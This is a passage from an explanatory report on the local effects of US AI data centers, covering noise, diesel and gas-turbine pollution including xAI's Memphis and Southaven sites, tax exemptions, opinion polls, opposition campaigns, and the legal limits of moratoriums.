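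Low tones carry far and are hard to block because air absorbs little of their energy, they bend around walls and earth banks, and houses keep them out less well than higher sounds. Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which reflect the ear's lower sensitivity to bass by subtracting about 16 decibels at 125 Hz. A data center can therefore meet the limit while its neighbors hear a hum indoors. The C-weighted scale, dB(C), subtracts much less at low frequencies.

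Operators can make data centers much quieter, but low-frequency noise may remain. Residents of the Great Oak subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, complained about neighboring Amazon data centers and reported readings of up to 65 dB(A) at night. Amazon modified its fans, which the community estimated cost $30 million. According to *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026), reported levels fell from about 58–65 dB(A) to 48–55 dB(A). A fall of 10 decibels removes 90% of the sound energy, and people usually hear it as roughly half as loud. But the strongest remaining tones were between 70 and 130 Hz, and C-weighted levels averaged 60 to 63 dB(C). The county has since moved toward limits that cover C-weighted noise and separate frequency bands.

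Residents near the turbine-powered Vantage site in Loudoun County similarly described a hum and vibration. A county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line, below the county's limit of 55, but compliance with the limit did not show that the complaints were unfounded.

Measurements are even less consistent in Southaven, Mississippi, where Elon Musk's xAI runs gas turbines for its data centers in neighboring Memphis, Tennessee. The mayor reported readings from 39 to 70 dB(A), and a television station's spot checks found 42 to 65. Jason Haley, who lives nearby, measured levels from the 40s to the mid-50s, according to the Mississippi Free Press. The Memphis Flyer reported that Haley and two neighbors sued over the noise in June 2026. Their complaint alleges more than 70 dB(A) at residential property lines. The readings came from different places and times, so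 they don't show what a typical household hears.

xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but a reporter who visited found that it did little to muffle the noise. One reason may be that low-frequency sound passes over barriers, as a researcher explained to the public radio station WPLN. In court, xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, have asked the judge to throw out several of the neighbors' claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

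Other developers try to address the complaint before they build. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026), for a project in Kentucky, models the expected noise and commits to bringing it as close as practical to a federal guideline. That guideline uses a 24-hour average of A-weighted noise and adds 10 decibels to nighttime noise. The target is sensible for overall loudness, but a site could meet it and still produce a persistent low tone.

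Bray and Dominici, both biostatisticians at Harvard, found no peer-reviewed study that had measured the noise of a named hyperscale data center in the United States, and none on the health of people who live near data centers. Research consistently links low-frequency noise from other sources to annoyance, but the evidence that it disturbs sleep is weaker. Those findings make the complaints plausible, but Bray and Dominici describe health damage from data centers as a hypothesis. They also warn that sites usually enter the record because someone complained, so quiet data centers may be missing from it.

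### Backup diesel

The standby generators at most large data centers burn diesel, and operators run them regularly to test them. In Rankin County, Mississippi, the developer AVAIO Digital has applied for a permit for 50 engines of 3 MW each. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the proposed permit would allow each engine 100 hours of maintenance running a year and unlimited running in emergencies, but does not clearly define an emergency. Running all 50 engines for 24 hours would burn about 250,000 gallons of diesel.

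Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figures for equipment without pollution controls imply that diesel generators emit about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as gas plants. But by these figures, a gas plant running all year would emit about twice as much as diesel generators of the same size running for 100 hours. Better exhaust controls, shorter tests and batteries can reduce diesel pollution considerably. Diesel pollution is a larger concern where the grid fails often or where a permit defines an emergency loosely.

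### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

On-site gas turbines pollute more because they can run day and night for months. xAI announced its first Memphis data center, now called Colossus 1, in June 2024 and soon began installing turbines there. The county health department had no permits on file for them that August. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines, but aerial photographs in April showed 35.

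Memphis's mayor said that only 15 of xAI's turbines were running. Thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The center represents the NAACP, a civil rights organization, against xAI, so its timeline is one side's account, though the images are stronger evidence than its interpretation of the law. After the NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the turbines that lacked permits. The county approved the other 15 in July.

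An xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven the same month. The grid could not supply the next data center, Colossus 2, as quickly as xAI wanted, so the company again brought in turbines, starting with 18 in Southaven. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines by July 2026, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. The plant's capacity was then about 1,775 MW, comparable to that of the state's largest power plants.

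Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines did not need air permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable and temporary turbines require permits. In March, at a meeting nearly three hours' drive from Southaven, Mississippi approved a separate permit for 41 turbines at the site. Opponents appealed the decision.

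The NAACP sued over the unpermitted turbines in April. It alleges that 27 of them, totaling 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is almost seven times the 250-ton threshold that the New Mexico gas plants' applications were written to stay under. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that as xAI added turbines, the alleged emissions rose to more than 5,000 tons a year, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

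These figures are estimates of what the plant could emit, not measurements of air quality. There is less direct evidence that the air has changed. One study of satellite data found that nitrogen dioxide in the Memphis area rose by 3% after xAI arrived, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Researchers at Empower Analytics estimated that more than 40 turbines in Southaven would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. The Southern Environmental Law Center released that study while opposing the permit, so an independent estimate would be useful.

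xAI argued that it had relied on the state's advice. The Justice Department took the company's side in June, telling the court that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines did not qualify for the exemption for mobile sources, Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. The judge accepted that the state had told xAI of its view, but held that the court did not have to follow it. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding what penalties xAI might owe.

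A permit would have required regulators to determine the best available pollution controls for a plant of this size, and the owner to use them for as long as the plant ran, as the NAACP explains in its complaint. In July 2026, xAI agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, which the company said would take a year (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). xAI still has the disputed permit for 41 turbines, so the agreement does not end gas generation in Southaven.

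The possible fines are small compared with the value of starting early. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation every day for a year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. The energy data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or about $5 billion to $6 billion for 495 MW. Revenue is not profit, and xAI may earn less. Still, the company stands to lose more from an order to switch off its turbines than from a fine.

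### Sales-tax exemptions

State sales-tax exemptions often cover cooling equipment and generators as well as servers. Operators replace their chips every few years, so they save on sales tax again each time. Cities and counties can also offer a property-tax abatement, which reduces the annual tax on a project's land, buildings or equipment for a set period.

Virginia officials estimated that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers would cost about $1.5 million a year, according to MultiState. It cost $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, up 118% from the year before, according to state figures reported by webhosting.today (2026). At Northern Virginia's 6% sales tax, that is about $27 billion of purchases. The legislature had exempted a category of equipment without capping the total, so the cost rose with the AI boom.

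Texas also underestimated how much tax revenue it would give up. In 2023 it expected to lose about $130 million in 2025, but two years later it put the figure above $1 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The state comptroller now forecasts an annual cost of nearly $1.8 billion by fiscal year 2030, about $500 million more than this year, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Texas has also raised a multiyear projection to over $3 billion.

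LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) warned in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* that rapid growth was making state cost estimates unreliable. They work for Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and often criticizes them. The group found that at least 14 states had failed to disclose how much revenue they were losing to data centers, according to Fortune (2026). Residents of those states cannot compare this loss with the jobs or local taxes that data centers bring.

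National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) defends the exemptions, arguing that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so a data center receives ordinary treatment rather than a special favor. The practice makes economic sense because a tax on equipment raises the cost of whatever the business sells, and customers may then pay sales tax on the higher price.

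But an exemption can follow sound tax principles and still reduce state revenue. Virginia lost the full $1.6 billion if companies would have bought the same servers for the same sites without the exemption, and less if some would have built elsewhere. Industry leaders in Texas warn that the state could lose its place as the top destination for data centers if it ends its exemption. That warning is plausible while neighboring states offer the same break, but companies that benefit from the exemption have an incentive to exaggerate the risk.

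Virginia and Ohio had changed their policies by mid-2026, and governors or legislators in at least five other states had proposed cuts. The table draws on the National Taxpayers Union for Ohio, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) for Virginia, and a March report by Fortune (2026) for the proposals.

| State | Action on the sales-tax exemption |
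|---|---|
| Virginia | Kept it but added a temporary tax on data centers' electricity |
| Ohio | Governor imposed a moratorium on exemptions |
| Washington | Lawmakers advanced a bill to end it for equipment replacements at existing sites |
| Illinois | Governor proposed a two-year pause |
| Arizona | Governor proposed full repeal |
| Michigan | Legislators introduced a repeal bill |
| Georgia | Legislators introduced a repeal bill; the governor had vetoed a two-year pause in 2024 |

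Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption and its House wanted to extend it with new restrictions, and the regular session ended in March without a budget. The compromise they later reached taxes data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028 and limits the total to $600 million a year. A site using 100 MW around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. Data centers would reach the statewide limit at an average demand of about 6.2 GW, and growth beyond that would raise no more money. Even at the limit, the tax would recover less than 40% of what the exemption cost in 2025.

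### Jobs and local revenue

Data centers create many construction jobs but relatively few permanent ones. Harress reports that the Southaven development is expected to include six data centers and create 100 jobs, or about 17 per data center. Rogers and colleagues note that the permanent jobs can be skilled and well paid, and that large projects can employ local tradespeople for years. Developers often advertise higher totals that include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid explain that the usual models estimate gross effects, without subtracting the jobs that the same land, workers or public money might otherwise have supported.

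Property tax is a much stronger argument for hosting data centers. In 2025, Loudoun County estimated that it collects close to $900 million a year from them, mostly by taxing the computers inside. That is about $2,000 for each resident, and it has helped the county keep other property taxes down. Few places can expect similar revenue, because Loudoun has so many data centers and taxes their equipment heavily. Computers also lose value quickly, so the revenue depends on operators to keep replacing them.

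The people who benefit from data center revenue are often not the ones who bear the burdens. Taxpayers across Virginia share the cost of the sales-tax exemption, while Loudoun keeps its property tax. Within the county, a household several miles from a data center can benefit from lower taxes without hearing the fans. Memphis has tried to correct this imbalance by reserving 25% of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its facilities. A county that grants a large property-tax abatement gives up the main compensation it could offer neighbors. Money alone may not satisfy those neighbors, since Loudoun's supervisors ended by-right approval despite the county's unusually large revenue.

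### Which harms can better design fix?

Noise does not have to grow in proportion to a data center's size. Bray and Dominici cite an engineering rule that doubling the power of cooling-tower fans adds about 3 decibels at the source. Slower fans, liquid cooling and greater distance from homes can offset that increase, and all are easier to choose before construction. Amazon's $30 million retrofit at Great Oak was expensive for a noise complaint, but the same amount would be 0.5% of the cost of a $6 billion project like the one in King George County.

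Dry cooling can also eliminate most of the local water use tied to computing, but it uses more electricity. If the grid connection is fixed, the operator cannot use that extra power for chips. A strict water limit could therefore slightly reduce the compute a site provides, even if the developer builds every planned building.

Some effects grow with the size of the site. A larger campus needs more backup engines, more equipment that qualifies for tax exemptions and usually more land. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, covers about 1,200 acres of former farmland. Pollution controls can reduce emissions from on-site turbines, but generating twice as much power with the same turbines still produces about twice the pollution. A grid connection can replace those turbines, as Vantage's neighbors in Loudoun hope it will, but power plants elsewhere may then burn more fuel.

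Objections to on-site gas turbines can delay a project much more than objections to water use or noise. A developer can often meet a water or noise limit by changing its equipment, but if it cannot use gas turbines, it may have to wait years for a grid connection.

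## Who opposes data centers, and how do they defeat a project?

Most Americans, including majorities of both parties, oppose building a data center near their home, but that opposition alone does not stop a project. Opponents usually win by learning of the project early and persuading an elected body that can still refuse it. Once that body has voted, the outcome depends much more on the courts.

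### What the polls show

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 53% in the same survey and has never exceeded 63% in Gallup's polls.

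Most later polls also found a majority against local data centers. The table draws on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, and *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that usually supports the technology industry. It also includes a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, which Pogorelec (2026) summarizes in *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*.

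| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Against a local data center | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first poll | February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 71% | About 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second poll | June 16–July 19 | 61% | 14% |
| Pew, from Pogorelec | July 20–August 9 | 60% "uncomfortable" | – |
| ITIF | Published August 26 | 46% | 26% |
| Rasmussen Reports (likely voters) | November 15–17 | 57% | 35% |

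The wording of the question greatly affects how much opposition a poll finds. Annenberg's first poll, taken at about the same time as Gallup's, found 22 points less opposition. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% chose that answer in the summer. Gallup offered no middle answer and asked specifically about data centers for AI. The 71% who were opposed in Gallup's poll probably include many people who only mildly dislike the idea.

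Changes within one pollster's results are a better guide to the trend. Opposition rose 12 points in four months in Annenberg's polls, and 5 points between July and November in Rasmussen's. In Pew's polls, the share saying data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in the summer, according to Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*. The share saying they were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

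Opposition crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. Annenberg's second poll found 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents against a local data center. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more polarized over the previous six months. Republicans have also become more critical, though. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who think data centers harm nearby residents' quality of life rose from 24% to 42% between January and the summer. In rural areas, where developers plan to put most new sites, half of residents now consider data centers bad for the environment, up from 32%.

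People's views of AI explain little of the rise in opposition to local data centers. In Annenberg's polls, opposition rose while expectations about AI's effect on the country barely changed. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but almost as likely to oppose a data center nearby (60% and 64%). Companies therefore can't count on the popularity of their AI products to reduce opposition to their data centers.

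Organized groups have spread quickly too. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, and there are now groups in 49 states. Petitions gathered nearly as many signatures in those three months as in the previous six. Other counts are much lower, perhaps because they are older or define a group more strictly. Fortune reported 188 groups in 40 states in May 2026. These counts are a better measure of how widely opposition has spread than of how many people take part, because a group may be a few neighbors with a Facebook page or an organization like the 55-year-old Citizens for Fauquier County in Virginia.

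### Why people object

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining objections were to AI itself.

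People who argue about data centers online give similar reasons, but they complain much more about secrecy. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected about 800 posts and 102,328 comments from Reddit. A language model labeled each post as favorable, opposed or neither. To check the model, two people labeled a sample of 300 posts. It agreed with them less closely (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with each other (0.79).

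The model classed 243 posts as opposed, 96 as favorable and 456 as neither. The opposing posts also drew 8.5 times as many comments as the favorable ones. The researchers then used software to group the opposing posts by argument:

| Main argument | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
| Use of water, electricity and other resources | 42.8% |
| Secrecy and disputed approvals | 34.2% |
| Political calls to stop or pause construction | 12.8% |
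| Who benefits and who pays | 8.2% |

These are shares of posts, not of people, and Reddit users are not typical of the towns where developers want to build. Some of the posts were about projects in Canada. The labeling rules also affected the results. The researchers told the model to count any post that raised concerns about resources, costs or health as opposed, even if its author had not taken a side. They also told it to count news of a rejected project as opposed, which probably increased the share for disputed approvals.

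The ranking is therefore rough, but secrecy is also a prominent complaint in real disputes. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez 2026), a study for the climate advisory firm Carbon Direct, used nearly 500 public documents to examine seven defeated or stalled projects, and found that secrecy was the main complaint in four of them. Gallup's respondents may have mentioned it less because most were not facing a particular proposal, and so had little reason to complain about confidentiality agreements between developers and towns.

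### Which communities have stopped projects?

The seven cases come from a larger set of 46 projects in 20 states that opponents stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Gutierrez included a project only if local opposition was a primary or substantial cause of its failure, and left out those that failed for other reasons, such as lack of a grid connection. Developers withdrew 20 projects before a formal vote, and boards or councils formally refused only 7. Moratoriums, court orders, election defeats and unresolved zoning disputes stalled another 14. Three developers came back with revised plans, and three local governments banned data centers through their zoning codes. These figures add up to 47, not 46, so the study may have counted one project twice.

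Gutierrez compared the neighborhoods within three miles of each site with the rest of the country. Median household income near the sites was about $82,000, slightly above the national figure of $77,000. Only 2 of the 46 areas ranked in the top fifth nationally for their share of low-income residents, and only 4 for their share of people of color. If the sites had been spread evenly across American neighborhoods, about 9 would have been in the top fifth on each measure.

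Gutierrez concludes that the communities most exposed to pollution are largely missing from the record of successful opposition. The study's figures fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because it does not compare the defeated projects with ones that went ahead. Developers may have proposed few large campuses in poor neighborhoods. The study also describes the successful communities as slightly whiter than average, but only 21 of the 46 had a smaller share of people of color than the median American neighborhood.

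Poorer communities can defeat a project, especially with outside help. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a data center campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant. The area around the site is poorer than 86% of American neighborhoods. Residents worked with state and national environmental groups, and three days before the county's vote in April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center released a Harvard study that estimated the gas plant's health costs at $625 million. Residents cited that figure repeatedly at the hearing, and the board rejected the project.

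### How a campaign works

A campaign starts when residents find out about the project, which may be months after the developer first approached local officials. Developers use shell companies and confidentiality agreements to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors. Residents often discover the buyer through public-records requests, land records or zoning notices. Gutierrez found that in every case that reached formal permitting, the main objections and the core group of opponents were in place before the first public hearing.

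A developer can lose support because of secrecy even after officials have approved the project. In Peculiar, Missouri, the Board of Aldermen approved a rezoning 6–0 in April 2024. Under an agreement with the customer, the city and the developer kept its identity secret, and residents took each new disclosure as evidence of bad faith. Six months later, the same board voted unanimously to remove data centers from the zoning code.

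Opponents then try to fill the hearings. In August 2025, several hundred people came to a meeting in Monroe County, Georgia, and officials had to move it to a larger venue. The county board rejected the project 5–0. The opponents had no formal organization, but they had used a Facebook group, a newspaper column, yard signs and regular meetings at a restaurant. A large crowd shows elected officials that they could lose their seats if they vote for the project. The threat is credible because voters have already done this. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had supported a data center, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*.

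Some campaigns depend more on professional advice than on crowds. The developer Tract withdrew its first project west of Phoenix before any public hearing, after planners in two neighboring cities wrote formal letters against it. Neither city had the power to block the project, but their objections to its height and land use gave county officials grounds to refuse it. In San Marcos, Texas, river and aquifer groups supplied evidence about water. The planning commission rejected a data center there in March 2025, and in August the project failed to get the supermajority it needed from the city council. The developer returned with stricter promises about water use, but the council voted 5–2 against the project in February 2026.

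Opponents can also try to undo an approval. The town council in Warrenton, Virginia, granted Amazon a permit by 4–3 in February 2023. Citizens for Fauquier County campaigned against the project, and opponents sued for public records. After voters removed the council members who had approved the permit, the new council reversed the decision and a court ruled the permit illegal. Amazon had permission to build for almost two years, but its legal position weakened during that time. Opponents can take the question directly to voters as well. At least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers in the 2026 midterms, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026).

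Developers have begun to run campaigns of their own. Public relations firms now advise them to start a year or more before a vote, hire local people and study local politics before choosing a site, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up': Rising Backlash Forces Data Center Developers To Rethink Community Strategy* (2026). Even so, the news site Heatmap estimates that roughly 40% of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled. But the same company may build elsewhere, as the aftermath of defeats in Tucson, Arizona, and Caledonia, Wisconsin, shows.

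In 2026, someone shot at the home of an Indiana official who had supported a data center. Violence is not among the six forms of opposition that Gutierrez identified.

### Franklin Township: refusal before a vote

Google's defeat in Indianapolis in 2025 shows how strong opponents are when a project still needs a rezoning. Google wanted to build a roughly $1 billion campus on farmland in Franklin Township, on the city's southeast side. Its shell company concealed its involvement for nearly six months, until a resident's public-records request prompted a reporter at the public broadcaster WFYI to investigate. The reporter identified Google on July 1.

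Residents formed a group called Protect Franklin Township within days. They objected to the loss of farmland and the demand for water and energy, but their objection to the secrecy was one that people of both parties could support. At the development commission's vote in August, the crowd shouted "Sellouts!" The commission recommended the project anyway, but by September most members of the City-County Council opposed it.

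Because Google withdrew at the last minute, it had to wait only three months to reapply, rather than the year required after a refusal. Opponents had won, but they could not be sure that the project was over.

A local government can sometimes refuse to let a developer withdraw an application to avoid a denial. In Pittsylvania County, Balico asked to withdraw its rezoning application before the vote. The supervisors refused 5–2 and then rejected the rezoning 6–1, which prevented the developer from resubmitting it freely. Residents elsewhere could ask their officials to do the same where state and local rules allow it.

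### Prince William County: an approval that failed in court

The Prince William Digital Gateway would have put as many as 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres in Northern Virginia, beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. Its developers were Compass and QTS, which is owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Opponents lost the vote in December 2023, when the county's supervisors approved the rezoning 4–3 after a hearing that lasted more than a day.

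Opponents had to show that the county had broken the law, since a court does not usually overturn a rezoning just because residents dislike it or the vote was close. They found a mistake in how the county had announced the hearings. Virginia requires a county to advertise a rezoning hearing in a newspaper on a set schedule, so that residents have time to read the plans and respond. In August 2025, a judge ruled that the county had not met these requirements and that the rezonings were void. Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld the ruling in the spring of 2026, Bisnow reported.

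The lawsuit succeeded because the county hadn't properly advertised its hearings, not because of noise, power or damage to the battlefield. Such a ruling doesn't ban data centers from the land, and a county can generally correct the mistake by advertising new hearings and voting again. But the developers would need to win the new vote after public opinion had turned sharply against data centers. They had also spent more than two years without a secure right to build.

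The case gives opponents a reason to examine every notice, deadline and document, even if they expect to lose the vote. It also gives developers a reason to check the county's work, because they bear most of the cost of its mistakes. A lawsuit like this is much less useful against a county that follows its procedures carefully.

### Saline Township: a refusal that did not hold

Related Digital wanted to build a $16 billion, 1.4 GW data center for Oracle and OpenAI on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, near Ann Arbor. The township board refused the rezoning 4–1 in September 2025, but opponents still failed to stop it. The state commission approved the project's power contracts that December. Fortune wrote that residents had voted against the data center, but the vote was the board's.

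Related Digital and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township had unlawfully excluded data centers. Michigan law generally forbids a local government to exclude a land use completely if there is a demonstrated need for it in the area. The township's refusal had strong local support, but that was no defense to the claim.

The board settled in October, before a court had ruled on the claim. The settlement allowed the data center but set conditions on how the developer could build and operate it, and it provided about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes. Construction soon began. Settling was understandable for a small township. If it had fought and lost, it might have paid large legal bills and ended up with the same data center and fewer conditions.

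Indianapolis and Saline Township could both refuse a rezoning, and the main difference was how the companies responded. Google withdrew its application before the city could refuse it, while Related Digital was willing to challenge a refusal in court. Mural reports that a developer has also sued Chatham County, North Carolina, over a zoning decision, and local governments can expect more such lawsuits as projects become more valuable.

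Before a developer applies, a township can write its zoning code to allow data centers somewhere, with clear limits on noise, water and size. The developer will then find it harder to argue that the township has excluded them. Officials can also record specific planning reasons for refusing a particular site. A code like this would probably allow some data centers, which many opponents don't want, but a township that tries to keep them all out may have less control over any that are built.

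## What can a local or state moratorium legally stop?

A moratorium can temporarily stop a government from approving new data centers, usually for six months to a year. It generally cannot stop a project that already has its permits. The highest courts of Virginia and Pennsylvania have held that local governments have no power to adopt moratoriums. New York has the only statewide pause, and it applies only to certain environmental permits.

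### Where the power comes from

All American zoning derives from the police power, a state's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. States delegate part of this power to cities, counties and townships, and a local moratorium is valid only if the delegated power covers it. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveyed the law in all 50 states and found that states start from opposite assumptions. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Under Dillon's Rule, it may act only with the state's authorization, and courts resolve reasonable doubts about that authorization against it. Some states apply both. In Michigan, cities have home rule, while townships have only the powers the legislature gives them.

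At least 18 states have statutes that expressly allow some form of development moratorium. In most others, local governments rely on implied authority, and if someone sues, a court decides whether the moratorium was reasonable. That uncertainty has not deterred local governments in Ohio, Michigan and Georgia, which have no express statute but had more moratoriums in April 2026 than any other states.

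Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly. In 1975 its Supreme Court struck down Fairfax County's emergency freeze on site plans and preliminary subdivision plans because the state's zoning laws gave the county no such power, express or implied. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly held in 2001 that the power to enact a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. A New Jersey statute bans nearly all moratoriums but allows one of up to six months when there is a clear and imminent danger to health.

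The Fairfax ruling is the main reason to doubt that Loudoun County's November 2026 pause is legal. Loudoun had earlier concluded that it could not impose a blanket moratorium, according to Bommarito, and ended by-right approval instead. The county could argue that its pause differs from Fairfax's because a new data center in Loudoun needs a special exception that the supervisors are free to refuse. But under Dillon's Rule, the county would still need to identify a state law that lets it stop considering applications.

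Even when a local government has the power to impose a moratorium, it has to follow the correct procedure. Bommarito found that courts invalidate moratoriums most often for procedural defects. Many states require local governments to adopt a moratorium by ordinance, with formal notice and a hearing, because it suspends zoning rules that were adopted by ordinance. A South Carolina court threw out a freeze on building permits that a city council had adopted by simple motion. Notice rules like those that undid the Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County can therefore also undo a moratorium that data center opponents want.

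### How long can a freeze last?

The limits vary widely among the states that set them. The table gives some of the statutory limits in Bommarito's survey.

| State | First period | Longest total |
|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days | 2 years |
| Maine | 180 days | No fixed limit, but each renewal requires progress |
| Washington | 6 months, or 1 year with a work plan | No fixed limit, but each renewal requires a hearing |
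| Kentucky | 12 months | 12 months |
| Wisconsin | 12 months | 18 months |
| Minnesota | 12 months | About 30 months, or slightly more in some cases |
| Vermont | 2 years | Renewable |

The federal Constitution also limits how long a freeze can last. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a rule that restricts land use too severely can count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), more than 2,000 landowners near Lake Tahoe sought compensation for two successive building freezes totaling about 32 months. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary freeze is not automatically a taking, even if it prevents all development while it lasts. A court has to consider the property's value over its whole life, including the value it may regain when the freeze ends.

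Courts instead weigh three factors: how much money the owner lost, how much the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the rule applies broadly or singles someone out. Owners rarely win under this test. But the Supreme Court has suggested that freezes longer than a year deserve "special skepticism", and Bommarito considers a freeze of 6 to 18 months strongly defensible if the government uses the time to plan.

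Most local governments stay within that range. The median moratorium in Bommarito's data lasts 365 days, but the longest lasts ten years. In January 2026, Harvey County, Kansas, voted to pause data centers until the end of 2028, which is nearly 36 months and longer than the Lake Tahoe freezes. Local governments in Michigan have little case law to rely on, and no appellate court there has upheld a moratorium longer than six months.

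A government must also carry out the study and rulemaking that justified the moratorium. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in 1976 that a town must act in good faith, proceed promptly with its study and then adopt new rules without delay. California requires a written progress report ten days before a moratorium expires. North Carolina allows an extension only if the local government has taken all reasonable steps to address the original problem. If a county commissions no study and drafts no rules, a developer has good evidence that the moratorium is really a ban.

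### Why approved projects usually go ahead

A developer with a valid permit often has a vested right to finish the project under the rules that applied when the government approved it. In some states the right can begin earlier, when the developer files an application. The right exists for fairness, because a company that has bought equipment and started building in reliance on a permit would lose far more from a rule change than one that has only announced a plan. The company that has started building would also have a stronger claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

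North Carolina's moratorium statute exempts projects with building permits, accepted applications for special use permits, or vested development plans. ECO TIP West, which is suing Chatham County, says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the use was allowed by right. The company argues that the permit gave it vested rights that the county's moratorium cannot remove, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

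Other developers have challenged counties' power to adopt a moratorium at all. Hill County was the first in Texas to adopt one, although Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. The developer RCM Hill sued for $100 million. The commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the company dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. In Imperial County, California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues that the county failed to show the "current and immediate threat" that state law requires for an emergency freeze. At a hearing in July 2026, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm the freeze would prevent.

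WilmerHale, a law firm that advises AI and infrastructure companies, suggests these cases show that hastily adopted pauses are legally vulnerable. But none of the three had produced a final ruling against a moratorium when the firm wrote. Hill County gave in before a court could decide, which is better evidence of what a $100 million lawsuit could cost a rural county than of how courts in other states would rule.

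### What the moratoriums contain

Bommarito's inventory, which runs through April 2026, contains 222 moratoriums in 30 states. About 207 of them cover data centers. Some cover other projects, such as battery storage (16), solar farms (8) and wind turbines (3), either alongside data centers or instead of them. Marshall County, Indiana, for example, paused data centers, solar farms, batteries and carbon capture together for two years.

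The total of 222 includes proposed moratoriums and ones that have ended. Moratorium Nation (2026), the paper's companion website, lists 148 as in force, 24 as pending or proposed, and 50 as expired, replaced or rescinded. Using the total to measure how much of the country is closed to data centers would therefore overstate it by half.

Many of the moratoriums are poorly drafted. Bommarito analyzed 348 texts, a set that overlaps with the inventory but is not identical to it. He found that:

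- 59% did not define the use they restricted
- 77% contained no exemptions
- only about one in five had the detailed findings that courts expect
- 64% stated an intention to study the issue

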